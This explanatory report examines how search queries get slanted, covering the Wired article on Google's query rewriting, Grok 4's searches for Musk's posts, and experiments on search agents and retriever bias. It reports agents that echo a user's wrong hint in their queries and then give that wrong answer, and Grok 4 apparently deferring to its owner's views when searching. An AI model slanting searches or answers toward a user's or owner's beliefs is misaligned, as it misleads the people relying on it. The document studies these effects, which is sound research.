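The *Wired* article was an opinion piece called "How Google Alters Search Queries to Get at Your Wallet". Its author, Megan Gray, had been an attorney at the US Federal Trade Commission and an executive at DuckDuckGo, a rival search engine. She wrote that Google "just flat out deletes queries" and replaces them with more profitable ones, probably billions of times a day. In her example, a person searches for "children's clothing" and Google, without telling them, searches for "NIKOLAI-brand kidswear" instead.

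The accusation was technically plausible, since companies do train rewriters on business results. Gray's evidence was a slide she saw in court during the US government's antitrust case against Google. Spectators had "only a few seconds to scribble down the contents" of each exhibit, she wrote in a passage quoted by the *Columbia Journalism Review*. They could not easily check their notes because the judge had sealed documents and asked the government to take exhibits off the public internet.

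Danny Sullivan, who spoke for Google Search, replied on X within days. "We don't," he wrote, in a post reproduced by Search Engine Roundtable. He said that Google's advertising systems do not affect the unpaid results, and that Gray had misunderstood how Google matches advertisements to searches. But he also called it "no secret" that Search looks beyond a query's exact words, for example to correct spelling or find synonyms.

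Pixel Envy's *Available Evidence Does Not Support the Claim That Google Silently Alters Search* looked for a trial exhibit that might support Gray's claim. The closest match was a presentation on ranking with a flowchart that included a "query rewriter", but nothing in the presentation suggested that the rewriter did more than interpret what people meant.

*Wired* removed the article on 6 October 2023. In an editor's note quoted in The Verge Today's *Wired pulled its op ed saying google changes search terms* (2023), the magazine said that it had reviewed material received after publication and that the article did not meet its editorial standards. Gray complained that *Wired* had deleted the article without speaking to her, based on a single page from Google. She had asked to see all the pages shown in court, but said Google did not send them.

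Two days later, after reading Google's explanation of the page, she wrote that she "may have misunderstood it" and would have cut the children's clothing example if she'd had the chance. She stood by a broader claim, which Google also denied, that its search and advertising teams work together to turn non-commercial queries into commercial ones.

### What the slide showed

Google's press office gave the slide to a commentator, who posted it. Pixel Envy's *Some Followup on the Unfounded Claim Google Replaces Queries for Financial Gain* reports that the slide was titled "Advertisers benefit via closing recall gaps". Advertisers on Google bid on keywords. A recall gap occurs when a relevant ad isn't shown because its keyword differs from what the person typed. Google closes these gaps with semantic matching, which links a query to keywords with a similar or related meaning.

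Gray therefore seems to have read the example backwards, as a commenter quoted in Tsai's *Google Changes Search Queries to Show More Ads* (2023) concluded. On this reading, when a person types the brand name, semantic matching lets a shop that bid on "children's clothing" show them an ad. This matching changes which ads the person sees but does not select the ordinary results.

A reader of Tsai's blog suggested a simple check of the original claim. Searches for "car" and "bmw car" give very different results, so if Google were replacing general queries with brand names, people would notice pages full of one brand. This is a reasonable test for a substitution as crude as the one Gray described, but it would not detect a subtler one, such as adding "best price" to a fraction of searches.

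Gray's broader claim later gained a little support. Tsai quotes a report on trial documents about a seven-week emergency in 2019, when Google reassigned search and browser engineers to find out why growth in queries had slowed. One slide described a "strong separation between Ads and Search" but also described the teams as "working together to recapture this commercial intent". This is evidence that the teams cooperated on a commercial goal, but it doesn't show that Google replaced anyone's query.

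Pixel Envy also complained that Gray's story made the subject harder to investigate, because Google could deny a very specific accusation without answering more general questions about how advertising affects Search.

### What the court found about keyword matching

In August 2024, the US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. Its *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), which set the remedies, restates the court's findings on semantic matching, the practice of matching ads to searches by meaning. Until 2014, advertisers could choose to bid only on searches that matched their keyword exactly or with minor grammatical differences. Google then withdrew that choice, which brought more advertisers into each auction. The court called this effect "thickening" and found that the extra competition raised prices and Google's revenue.

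Google loosened the link between what people typed and what it matched, and earned money by doing so. But the change took control from advertisers, who could no longer keep their ads out of loosely related auctions. The finding does not concern the web pages that a search returns.

In September 2025 the court declined to order Google to bring exact matching back. By then it had been gone for more than ten years, and the main witness for restoring it, a digital marketing expert, had said only that it "would be useful". A Google executive testified that automated bidding had made it largely unnecessary. The court did order Google to disclose important changes to its ad auctions, because earlier changes had raised prices without advertisers noticing. These disclosures help advertisers but don't show people who search how Google interprets their queries.

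Both sides have appealed. The appeals court had not yet scheduled oral argument when the US Department of Justice filed its *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* on 21 October 2026.

### Intent and effect

The Grok case is much better evidence than the *Wired* article, mainly because people could read the queries. Anyone with a subscription could ask the same question, see what Grok searched for, change two words and try again. They could also find the runs that did not fit, which made the explanation more precise. A similar record in the Google case would have shown what a person typed, the text Google used to find web pages and the text it used to find ads. Google could have checked such records, but outsiders had to argue about one slide, which most of them had not seen.

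This difference makes it risky to conclude much from the small number of known cases. Grok 4 was unusually easy to catch because it displayed its queries on the screen. Some other companies return their products' queries through programming interfaces, but if a product hides its queries, a slanted one could go unnoticed for a long time. An honest company that hides its queries also has little way to show that they aren't slanted, other than asking people to trust it.

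Gray alleged a deliberate scheme, but neither the slide nor the later documents showed that Google was replacing queries. Anyone could see Grok's narrow searches, but there is no good evidence that xAI wanted them. The company had not published a system card, a document describing how it trained and tested the model, so outsiders could not rule out that something in training had encouraged deference to Musk. Still, the prompt, the effect of changing "you" to "one" and the run in which Grok searched for its own past statements are all more consistent with an accident.

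The cause made little difference to the person asking, because a deliberate order to consult Musk could have produced the same query and the same 19 posts. But it matters a lot to anyone trying to prevent such searches. An auditor who read only Grok's system prompt would have found an instruction to represent all sides, and might reasonably have concluded that Grok's searches were balanced.

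## Do the beliefs of the user or the model carry over into the queries?

Grok 4's searches for Musk's posts seem to have started from something the model assumed about itself. Users' searches also lean towards what they already believe. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) points out that people don't recognize the bias in these queries or correct for it. When a language model writes the query, it could remove the user's slant, pass it on or add one of its own. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that which of these happens depends heavily on the model.

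### A wrong hint from the user

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested what happens when a user suggests a wrong answer before a search agent starts work. For this test, a program generated 200 small "worlds", each a collection of one- or two-sentence documents. The documents describe made-up people and works, so no model could know the answers from training.

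In one world, the question is "Who was the author of the Tannerholt Meridian Tables?" Three records from the time support the correct answer, Dagny Vantiel, and three later documents support a wrong one, Maren Corvane. The rest are about other things. The program labels each document with the answer it supports, so nobody has to judge afterwards which answer a search result supported.

The agent has a keyword search tool, which returns the title and a few words of up to three documents, and a reader tool, which opens one document in full. It can use the tools eight times in total before it has to answer.

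Each agent received every question both on its own and with a mild hint from the user: "I believe the answer is Maren Corvane, but I'm not sure". The user then asked the agent to check. A good assistant would test the hint.

Counter-evidence here means a document that supports the correct answer. An agent can fail to use it at three stages. Its queries may never retrieve such a document, it may see one in the results but not open it, or it may open one and give the hinted answer anyway. The table shows how many percentage points each model lost because of the hint, with small gains shown as negative numbers. The last column covers only the runs in which the agent opened counter-evidence.

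| Model | Correct answers lost | Retrieval of counter-evidence lost | Opening of counter-evidence lost | Gave the wrong answer anyway, without hint → with hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 | 19% → 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 | 1% → 0% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 | 2% → 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 23% → 45% |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 1% → 25% |
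| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 5% → 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | 0.0 | −1.5 | 0% → 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −1.5 | 1% → 1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −0.5 | 0% → 0% |

With the hint, queries from OpenAI's two models, Luna and Sol, seldom found the evidence needed to correct the user. Luna retrieved counter-evidence in about 21% of the worlds with the hint, compared with 76% without it. When either model did open a document supporting the correct answer, it rarely or never repeated the user's mistake.

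Qwen3-Next still retrieved counter-evidence fairly often but opened it in only 26% of the worlds, down from 58%. Haiku 4.5, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5 mostly retrieved and opened it as before, but gave the hinted answer more often. A better query would not have helped these three much, because they already had the right document.

Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable harm, though the confidence intervals allow for a loss of up to about two points. Haiku 4.5 lost 15 points. Xiao and Yu left out a fifth Claude model, Fable 5, because it returned many empty responses, and did so twice as often without the hint as with it.

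### Preference or repetition?

The hint raised the share of queries containing the wrong candidate's name from 14% to 79% for Luna and from 15% to 68% for Sol. Without the hint, Luna presumably used the name because it had come across it in earlier results. With the hint, the share of Luna's searches that returned mostly documents for the wrong candidate rose from 40% to 84%, while the share that returned mostly documents for the right one fell from 41% to 9%.

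Xiao and Yu caution that although the agent appears to be searching for confirmation, their search tool cannot distinguish this from simply repeating a name. The tool matches words, so any query that contains "Maren Corvane" favours documents that contain her name, whatever the agent's reason for including it. The set-up may also exaggerate the effect. Three documents in each world support the wrong candidate and a search returns at most three, so one query with her name could return only those documents.

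Putting the name in a query is also a natural way to check whether Corvane was the author, as the user asked. The mistake is to include it in every query. Opus 5 used the hinted name in 29% of its queries, up from 16%, and lost no accuracy, probably because its other queries left the name out.

The same habit can help when the user is right. A correct hint raised accuracy by 2 to 30.5 points, and Luna gained the most. The harm in practice depends on how often users guess wrong, which was not measured here. The experiment also can't show whether the models were seeking confirmation, trusting the user or trying to please them.

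A slanted query can matter even if it retrieves both sides, because it may change their order. In a related test, Xiao and Yu kept the same three documents on the first page and swapped the one for the wrong answer with the one for the right answer. Putting the wrong one first made nine of the ten models choose the wrong answer more often, by between 8 and 66 points. (The result for the tenth, Fable 5, was unclear because of missing responses.)

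### Two instructions that might help

Xiao and Yu then kept the wrong hint and added one of two sentences to the agent's standing instructions. They told the agent either to search explicitly for evidence against its leading hypothesis ("seek-disconfirming") or to open at least one source for "each candidate answer you have seen" ("read-both-sides"). They tested six models.

| Model | Points lost to the hint | Change with "seek-disconfirming" | Change with "read-both-sides" |
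|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | +30.0 | +16.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | +40.0 | +21.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | +23.0 | +1.5 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | +30.1 | +11.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | −10.5 | −12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | none detected | −1.0 | −2.0 |

Telling the agent to look for opposing evidence recovered nearly all of Sol's loss and about two-thirds of Luna's. Because both models also retrieved counter-evidence much more often, the recovery is good evidence that their queries had caused most of the harm. Asking them to read both sides helped about half as much, possibly because the wording lets an agent that has seen only one candidate satisfy the instruction by opening one source.

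The other models showed no consistent pattern. GLM-5 gained 30 points although it opened counter-evidence barely more often, so the instruction must have changed how it used the documents. MiniMax opened more counter-evidence but became less accurate. Sonnet 4.6, which had no problem to fix, stayed about the same.

An operator could easily add such a sentence, but should test it on the model in question first. Xiao and Yu call these results exploratory. They tested the sentences only with a wrong hint, so the table doesn't show what happens when the user is right or gives no hint.

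### Beliefs from earlier searches

An agent can also get stuck on an idea from its own earlier work. In another set of worlds, Xiao and Yu gave agents a made-up record of ten steps along a false trail, then checked whether any later search returned mainly documents from the productive trail. Qwen3-Next ran such a search in every world when it had no record, in 87% when the record showed ten steps about irrelevant documents, and in only 23.5% when it showed ten steps on the false trail.

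The false trail therefore mattered far more than the length of the record. Most other models lost much less, between 4 and 17 points compared with the irrelevant record, and MiniMax lost nothing. Describing the work as the agent's own or as somebody else's made no detectable difference, so starting a new chat and pasting in notes from the old one may not help.

### A test with real documents

The invented worlds make evidence easy to trace, but they are tiny. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) ran a comparable test in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, using about 100,000 real documents and questions that take several steps to answer. Their wrong hint was usually an answer the model had given from memory. They put it into the conversation as the assistant's own uncertain guess, then let the agent search for up to 20 rounds with a vector retriever.

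The guess did carry over into the queries. Qwen3.5's queries mentioned it 9 percentage points more often when the agent had been given it, and Nemotron's 2 points more often. But neither agent became worse at finding the pages that held the answer. Qwen3.5 retrieved 51% of them with the guess and 50% without it, while Nemotron retrieved 31% with it and 25% without it. The pages Qwen3.5 found with the guess differed somewhat from those it found without it, but two runs without the guess differed from each other just as much.

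The wrong guess still affected the answers. Qwen3.5 gave it as the final answer to 10% of the questions, compared with 2% when it wasn't given the guess. For Nemotron, the share rose from 3% to 21%. Eight of the ten Qwen3.5 runs that gave the wrong guess as the answer had retrieved a page with the right answer, but only three had opened one. None of the 21 such Nemotron runs had retrieved one, although the wrong guess did not worsen Nemotron's retrieval on average.

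Several differences could explain why wrong hints hurt retrieval so much for Luna and Sol but not at all for these two agents. The models were different, the hint came from the assistant instead of the user, and the agents had more searches and saw five results at a time. A vector retriever also depends less on one repeated name. Perhaps the most important difference is that each invented world held three documents supporting the wrong answer, while a real collection may have none that support a model's mistaken guess about an obscure fact. If so, wrong hints would do the most damage on disputed topics, where a search can find documents that support them.

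### When the model's guess becomes the query

In both experiments, the agent could have left the guess out of its query. Methods such as HyDE and Query2doc always include the model's guesses, right or wrong, because they search with pseudo-documents that the model generates.

Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?*, tested whether these passages were really invented. They had seven language models write passages about claims from three fact-checking collections, each with known evidence. They removed sentences that only repeated the claim, then used GPT-4o-mini, one of the seven models, to check whether each remaining sentence followed from the known evidence.

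Depending on the model, method and collection, between 28% and 84% of the passages contained such a sentence. The researchers call this knowledge leakage. The models had probably seen Wikipedia and similar sources in training, so they could write the evidence, or something very close to it, into the query before searching, which makes the evidence much easier to find.

The table shows the percentage of the known evidence that appeared in the top five results when GPT-4o-mini wrote the passages. The evidence for FEVER claims comes from Wikipedia, and the evidence for SciFact claims comes from scientific abstracts.

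| | Claim alone, all claims | With a passage containing known evidence | With any other passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER, BM25 and Query2doc | 31.0 | 40.5 | 23.8 |
| FEVER, vector retriever and HyDE | 26.8 | 40.0 | 23.4 |
| SciFact, BM25 and Query2doc | 51.2 | 63.3 | 45.9 |
| SciFact, vector retriever and HyDE | 55.1 | 68.4 | 50.8 |

Both methods improved retrieval on average, but the gains came from claims for which the model already knew the evidence. For the other claims, scores were lower than the average for searching with the claim alone. HyDE may therefore perform worse than it did on benchmarks when a company uses it to search internal files or last week's news, which the model has never seen.

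A weakness of this comparison is that the "claim alone" column averages over all claims, and the claims a model knows nothing about may simply be harder to find evidence for. Yoon and colleagues don't claim to have shown that leakage causes the gains.

Abe, Takeoka and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Query Expansion Fails for Unfamiliar and Ambiguous Queries*, made a fairer comparison. They asked a model each question directly, split the questions by whether it could answer, and measured every method separately on each group. On a set of real web queries, Query2doc raised BM25's ranking score by 4.0 points out of 100 for questions Llama 3 8B could answer and lowered the score by 1.1 points for those it could not.

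The unfamiliar questions were not harder to search for, since BM25 alone scored 27.2 on them and 20.1 on the familiar ones, though a higher starting score also leaves less room for improvement. The models in both studies are old and small, and newer ones store more knowledge, but the problem will remain for material such as a client's files, which no model has memorized.

Wrong names seem to cause much of the harm. Adding pseudo-documents or keywords improved BM25's results for unfamiliar "how" questions, but not for unfamiliar "what" and "who" questions. Abe and colleagues explain that an answer to a "who" question usually contains a proper noun, which retrievers weight heavily, while a slightly wrong explanation of how to do something still shares many words with a right one. Paraphrasing the question was safer and never made BM25's results worse on these web queries, probably because a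 model can reword a question without knowing the answer.

### Popular meanings and popular brands

A model's assumptions can also narrow a question that has several meanings. Abe and colleagues tested questions about names shared by at least four people or things, ranking the meanings by popularity using Wikipedia page views. Rewriting generally helped, or at least didn't hurt, searches for documents about the most popular meaning, but it was less helpful or even harmful for rarer ones. Someone asking about the less famous of two people with the same name may get better results without a rewriter.

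Ordinary scores can hide this narrowing. On a set of ambiguous web queries, adding keywords raised BM25's score for the top ten results by 11 points, but the share of relevant documents in the top hundred fell from 59% to 41%. This is consistent with the added words favouring one meaning and pushing out documents about the others.

Something similar may happen with products. Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, asked three AI search products for recommendations on the Italian market, in questions that named no brand. With GPT-5.5, they could also read the queries in order. The model writes its first query before it has seen any web page, so any brand name in that query must come from the model.

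Monaco and colleagues report that popular brands gain an advantage in these early queries "in some contexts". They build on Chen and Koudas's earlier observation that models add brands learned in training to their searches. A small company with an excellent website could still lose out because the search named its competitors. A shopper might not mind, since well-known brands often earn their reputation through quality, but would probably assume that the initial search didn't favour any brand.

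### Language, region, gender and politics

Language is the only one of these four that has been substantially measured in the queries themselves. *CocoonBench*, by Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026), contains 200 questions that each require names available only in certain languages. To find one Bosnian town, for example, an agent has to identify a church named only in French and a person named only in Serbian. The researchers gave ten models each question in Chinese, English and a third language connected with the answer, and used software to identify the language of every query.

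Agents stayed in the user's language or fell back on English in only 5.8% of the errors that the researchers could classify. In 22.2%, the agent switched to a language that did not help, and in 37.8% it used at least one of the necessary languages but stopped before covering them all. In most of the remaining errors, the agent reached the right languages but failed to connect the evidence.

So the agents do search in other languages, but often not in the right ones. These figures describe mistakes on puzzles built to require several languages, so they can't show how often an ordinary question, such as one about French pensions, leads to searches only in English. Zeng and colleagues also count a language as used even if the agent only opened a page in it, so the queries may have been in fewer languages than the agents were counted as using.

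Wrong-language errors were more common when questions were asked in the third language (34%) than in Chinese (17%) or English (14%), partly because of how the errors are defined. If a question needs two languages and the user writes in one of them, an agent that misses the other can't be classed as having "stopped too early", so its error usually counts as a wrong language instead.

There is very little evidence on politics and gender in rewritten queries. *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (2026) covers elections in the EU and the US, but it measures which parties and politicians appear in search results and chatbot answers rather than in rewritten queries. A chatbot's answer could favour a party because of the query it searched with, the sources it found or the way it wrote the answer, and the answer alone doesn't show which.

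The closest work on gender concerns the suggestions that a search engine shows while someone types. *Auditing Search Query Suggestion Bias Through Recursive Algorithm Interrogation* (2026) found that suggestions about German politicians were more often political for women than for men, which differs from earlier results. But these suggestions are not rewrites of a question, and users can see and ignore them. *Investigating Bias in Political Search Query Suggestions by Relative Comparison with LLMs* (2024), which also studied such suggestions, noted that "research on bias in search queries is scarce".

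This gap should not be hard to fill. A researcher could ask a search agent the same question about a male and a female politician, or about two parties or regions, and compare the queries it writes. With real politicians, some differences in the queries would be reasonable because their careers differ. Using invented politicians, in worlds like those of Xiao and Yu, would avoid that problem.

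## Does rewriting reduce or worsen the biases of the retriever?

A hint from the user or a guess by the model can slant a query, but retrievers can also be biased themselves. For example, many dense retrievers score short documents higher than long ones, even when both contain the answer. In the main study of how rewriting affects such biases, every rewriting method lowered the average measured bias. However, part of the drop is probably noise, and in the hardest test the retrievers still usually selected a document without the answer.

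Before language models wrote queries, Wilkie and Azzopardi (2017) studied this question in *An Initial Investigation of Query Expansion Bias*. They tested the method of adding words from the top few results to the query. They ran a very large set of two-word queries, counted how often each document came up, and used the Gini coefficient to measure how unequal these counts were. Adding more words improved the results but concentrated them on fewer documents. This makes sense because documents that already rank highly supply the words for the next search. Some concentration may be harmless, since most collections contain documents that hardly anyone needs.

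### Four biases

Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) built the ColDeR benchmark in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* to measure which surface features lead retrievers to rank a document higher. They took Wikipedia passages in which other researchers had labelled the facts, turned facts into questions, and assembled pairs of documents for each question. In each pair below, both documents contain the answer.

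| Bias | Question | Document with the favoured feature | Comparison document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity: favouring short documents | "What series is Lost Verizon part of?" | One sentence, which says it is an episode of *The Simpsons* | The same sentence, then the air date and the plot |
| Literal match: favouring the query's exact words | "When was Seyhun born?" | A biography that calls him "Seyhun" | The same biography, but with the name "Houshang Seyhoun" |
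| Position: favouring answers near the start | "Which country is Wonyong Sung a citizen of?" | Starts by describing him as a South Korean professor | Lists other people called Won-yong first |
| Repetition: favouring repeated names | "Where was James Paul Maher born?" | His birthplace, then two sentences that name him again | His birthplace, then two sentences that call him "he" |

These preferences are not always mistakes. Someone who asks which series an episode belongs to may well prefer one sentence to a whole page, and an exact match on an unusual name is good evidence that a document is about the right person. The preferences do harm when the retriever ranks a document highly because of these features even though it doesn't contain the answer.

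### What rewriting did to the measured bias

In *Masking or Mitigating?*, Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) tested five rewriting methods on six retrievers, with 200 ColDeR pairs for each bias. In the simplest, a language model rephrases the question. HyDE searches with an invented passage, and Query2Doc adds such a passage to the question. The other two methods are HyDE and Query2Doc run with a model first trained on the Wikipedia passage behind each pair.

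For each pair, they subtracted one retrieval score from the other:

δ = S(q, D₁) − S(q, D₂)

S is the retriever's score for a document given the query q, D₁ is the document with the favoured feature, and D₂ is the comparison document. A positive δ means that the retriever preferred the feature. They then summarized the differences for all n pairs in a t-statistic:

t = (average of δ) / (standard deviation of δ / √n)

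The standard deviation measures how much the differences vary from pair to pair. A large t therefore means the preference is large compared with this variation, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Because t has no units, it can also be compared across retrievers that score on different scales.

The table shows the average size of t, ignoring its sign, over 24 combinations of six retrievers and four biases.

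| Query sent to the retriever | Average t | Combinations with a statistically significant bias |
|---|---|---|
| User's question | 8.72 | 21 of 24 |
| Simple rewrite | 4.02 | 13 of 24 |
| HyDE | 6.95 | 20 of 24 |
| HyDE, model trained on the source passage | 6.78 | 19 of 24 |
| Query2Doc | 6.15 | 16 of 24 |
| Query2Doc, model trained on the source passage | 6.07 | 17 of 24 |

With 200 pairs, a t of 8.72 means the average difference was about 0.62 standard deviations, and a t of 4.02 means it was about 0.28. By this measure, simple rewriting more than halved the bias, and the more elaborate methods reduced it less.

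Brevity bias was the strongest before rewriting, with a t of 15.57. Simple rewriting reduced it to 6.62 and HyDE to 11.10. Query2Doc reduced position bias the most, from 5.28 to 2.81, while HyDE left it almost unchanged at 5.39. Neither HyDE nor Query2Doc reduced repetition bias much, probably because a passage written to answer a question about someone tends to repeat that person's name.

The rewriter in these tests was Gemma 3, an open model with 12 billion parameters. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters showed similar patterns. Both are small, and a stronger model might write quite different passages.

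### Masking a bias without removing it

The t-statistic can fall because the average preference shrinks or because the differences vary more from pair to pair. Here is an invented example with four pairs.

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 | Average δ | Standard deviation | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's question | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.82 | 4.9 |
| Rewritten query | −2 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 3.37 | 1.2 |

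The average preference for the favoured feature is 2 points in both rows, but t falls by three-quarters because the scores are noisier. The added noise masks the bias. A rewrite would have to bring the average difference close to zero to remove it.

The noise changes some results. In Pair 1, the comparison document now ranks higher, but this is because the scores have become less predictable. The same noise could just as easily push down a document that should rank first.

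Goyal and colleagues argue that this is largely what simple rewriting did. Their evidence is indirect because they don't report the average differences and the variation separately. They used Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings, to measure how closely the retrieval scores followed each feature. Its absolute value runs from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (the same or exactly opposite order). The first row below gives this value for the user's question, and the other rows show how much each method changed it. A plus sign means that the scores followed the feature more closely than they did for the user's question.

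| | Brevity | Literal match | Position | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's question | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Simple rewrite | −10% | +7% | +373% | +112% |
| HyDE | −56% | −20% | +2% | +59% |
| HyDE, trained model | −49% | −19% | −54% | +9% |
| Query2Doc | −48% | −36% | +55% | +13% |
| Query2Doc, trained model | −53% | −32% | −23% | +21% |

Simple rewriting more than halved the t-statistic for repetition, from 5.17 to 2.37, but the scores followed repetition more closely than before. HyDE and Query2Doc, which looked weaker in the earlier table, roughly halved the correlation between scores and document length. The passages they invent are much longer than a question, which may make their vectors more similar to those of longer documents.

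Some of these figures are less reliable than they look. The 373% increase starts from a correlation of only 0.11 and is an average over six retrievers, so one that started near zero could account for much of it. The measures of literal match and repetition both depend on how the query's words occur in the document, so rewriting the query changes the measure as well as the score. The figures for brevity and position don't have this problem, because they depend only on the document.

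The rewrites make the noise explanation more believable. The simple rewriter turned "Where was Cesare Mori born?" into "What is the birthplace of Cesare Mori?", and it lengthened queries by one word on average. Such small changes seem unlikely to remove a retriever's bias toward short documents. The rewriter also kept the important names intact in only 72.5% of cases, which could easily make scores more erratic.

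HyDE made a worse mistake on the same question, generating a passage about the death of Cesare Borgia, who lived centuries earlier. If both documents in a pair are about Mori, neither matches this passage well, and it is partly luck which one scores higher. Mistakes like this could lower t, which would count as an improvement even though the search had become worse.

### When the biases combine

Fayyaz and colleagues also built 250 harder pairs, in which one document has several favoured features but no answer. For "Who is the publisher of Assassin's Creed Unity?", the first document repeats the game's name and says that it received mixed reviews. The second names the publisher, Ubisoft, but in the middle of eight sentences about a town in Nigeria. A retriever is right if it scores the second document higher, so random choice would be right half the time. None of the eight retrievers tested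 was right more than 8% of the time.

Goyal and colleagues ran this test with rewritten queries and reported the percentage of correct choices for three retrievers.

| Retriever | User's question | Simple rewrite | HyDE | HyDE, trained model | Query2Doc | Query2Doc, trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCoDR | 2.0 | 3.6 | 20.0 | 26.0 | 18.0 | 19.2 |
| Contriever | 0.8 | 0.8 | 4.0 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
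| RetroMAE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 3.2 |

Simple rewriting had produced the largest drop in t, but it made almost no difference here. The invented passages helped more, especially with CoCoDR. The best result, 26%, came from a model trained on the source passage ten times, which a real system could not do for a document it has yet to find. Ordinary HyDE gives a more realistic figure of 20%, meaning the retriever still chose the wrong document four times out of five.

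The improvement may also have little to do with bias. If the model's training data included the game's publisher, the model can write "Ubisoft" in its invented passage, which then resembles the document with the answer. Yoon and colleagues described this effect as knowledge leakage. Goyal and colleagues instead credit the lower sensitivity to surface features, but they did not compare invented passages that contained the right answer with those that did not.

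These pairs are also deliberately unfair, since few real documents have only one useful sentence, surrounded by facts about an unrelated town. Ordinary searches should therefore fail much less often.

Still, choosing the wrong document can lead to a wrong answer. When Fayyaz and colleagues gave GPT-4o the document with the evidence, it answered 93.6% of the questions correctly. With the document that lacked the answer, it did slightly worse than with no document, partly because it sometimes replied that the document did not provide the information. Goyal and colleagues did not test final answers, so their study can't show how many of these errors rewriting would prevent.

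### The same method on different retrievers

CoCoDR improved the most in the combined test, but it appeared to get worse when the four biases were tested separately. Its average t-statistic rose from 4.09 to 7.66 with HyDE and to 7.89 with Query2Doc. The combined test is probably the better guide for choosing a system, because it checks whether the document with the answer scores higher. But a rewriter can also do well on this test by generating the answer itself, so neither result settles whether HyDE makes CoCoDR less biased.

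The effect differed for other retrievers. Query2Doc lowered t from 10.72 to 4.58 for Dragon RoBERTa and from 9.73 to 4.01 for the related Dragon+, but only from 8.28 to 7.62 for RetroMAE. ColBERTv2, which compares texts piece by piece instead of as single vectors, stayed between 5.03 and 5.46 with every rewriting method. Simple rewriting lowered t for all six retrievers, but the correlations suggest this consistency is less reassuring than it seems.

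As with retrieval quality, a rewriting method that reduced bias in one system may not do so in another, so a change of retriever is a good reason to test for bias again.

### Word choice and machine-written documents

Goyal and colleagues distinguish biases already present in a document's vector from biases that arise when the retriever compares a query with the document. Literal matching depends on the words in the query, so a rewriter can affect it directly.

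Word choice can also affect whether a search favours human or machine writing. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?*, had Llama 3 rewrite the documents in eight collections and GPT-4 rephrase the questions. They searched the human and machine versions of the documents together and measured preference on a scale from −1 to 1, where positive numbers mean a preference for human-written documents and negative numbers a preference for machine-written ones.

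With the original questions, BM25 favored the human-written documents in all eight collections. Rephrasing the questions weakened this bias or slightly reversed it. The bias fell from 0.366 to 0.014 on ANTIQUE, a set of informal forum answers, and from 0.118 to −0.016 on HotpotQA. On MS MARCO, a set of web pages, it fell only from 0.346 to 0.194. This happens because people and language models use somewhat different words, and BM25 ranks documents higher when their vocabulary is closer to the query's.

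By this measure, rewriting mostly made BM25 more neutral. As a result, adding a rewriter could unintentionally move some traffic from human-written pages to machine-written pages with the same content.

### Biases in the document vectors

A dense retriever usually turns every document into a vector before it receives a query. If that vector mostly reflects the opening paragraphs, rewriting the query can't restore what the vector leaves out. Goyal and colleagues therefore think that fixing position bias requires changing the retriever. Their results support this only partly, since Query2Doc nearly halved t for position and HyDE with the trained model halved the correlation.

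Studies of retrievers provide better evidence. The six that Goyal and colleagues tested are from 2021 to 2023, but newer ones have the same problem. *Position-Aware Heterogeneous Information Retrieval Benchmark* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten popular models, including Qwen3-Embedding, and compared their retrieval scores for answers in different parts of a document. In documents of up to 512 tokens (word pieces), the score for the worst position was on average 18% below that for the best. In the longest documents, of up to 2,048 tokens, the gap was 41%. Most models favoured early text, but NV-Embed-v2 favoured late text, so a query style designed around one model's weakness might not suit another.

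Training can remove much of this bias. In *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, Yu, Han and Park (2026) trained eight language models as retrievers, using questions whose answers were at the beginning, middle or end of documents. All eight learned to favour the position that their training data favoured. Spreading the answers evenly reduced sensitivity to position by 56% to 87%. ModernBERT-base had a 43% gap between its best and worst positions after training on early answers, but 9% after balanced training. Its average retrieval score also rose, from 0.466 to 0.516.

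Retrievers can also learn to prefer certain documents regardless of the query. Valentini, Altszyler and Fajcik (2026), in *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?*, showed this by adding a meaningless tag to 90% of the relevant documents in a training set and 10% of the others. After training, the retriever was worse at finding relevant documents that lacked the tag. BM25, which does not learn from relevance labels, showed no such effect.

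Valentini and colleagues then looked for a natural version of the tag in three widely used retrievers. A simple classifier received only a document's vector, without any query, and predicted whether annotators had marked the document as relevant to some question. It did better than chance on most collections, though not on two scientific ones. The retrievers had more trouble finding documents that the classifier rated low, even when the researchers compared those documents with otherwise similar ones that it rated high.

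The favoured documents tended to be complete, self-contained summaries of mainstream topics, while the others were more often niche, fragmentary or highly technical. This is consistent with the preference for short documents, because the longer documents in ColDeR's brevity pairs contain extra sentences that don't help answer the question.

An engineer looking for an obscure technical note could therefore be at a disadvantage no matter how well the rewriter words the query. More specific terms might still raise the note's score enough for the retriever to return it, but Valentini and colleagues did not test rewritten queries.

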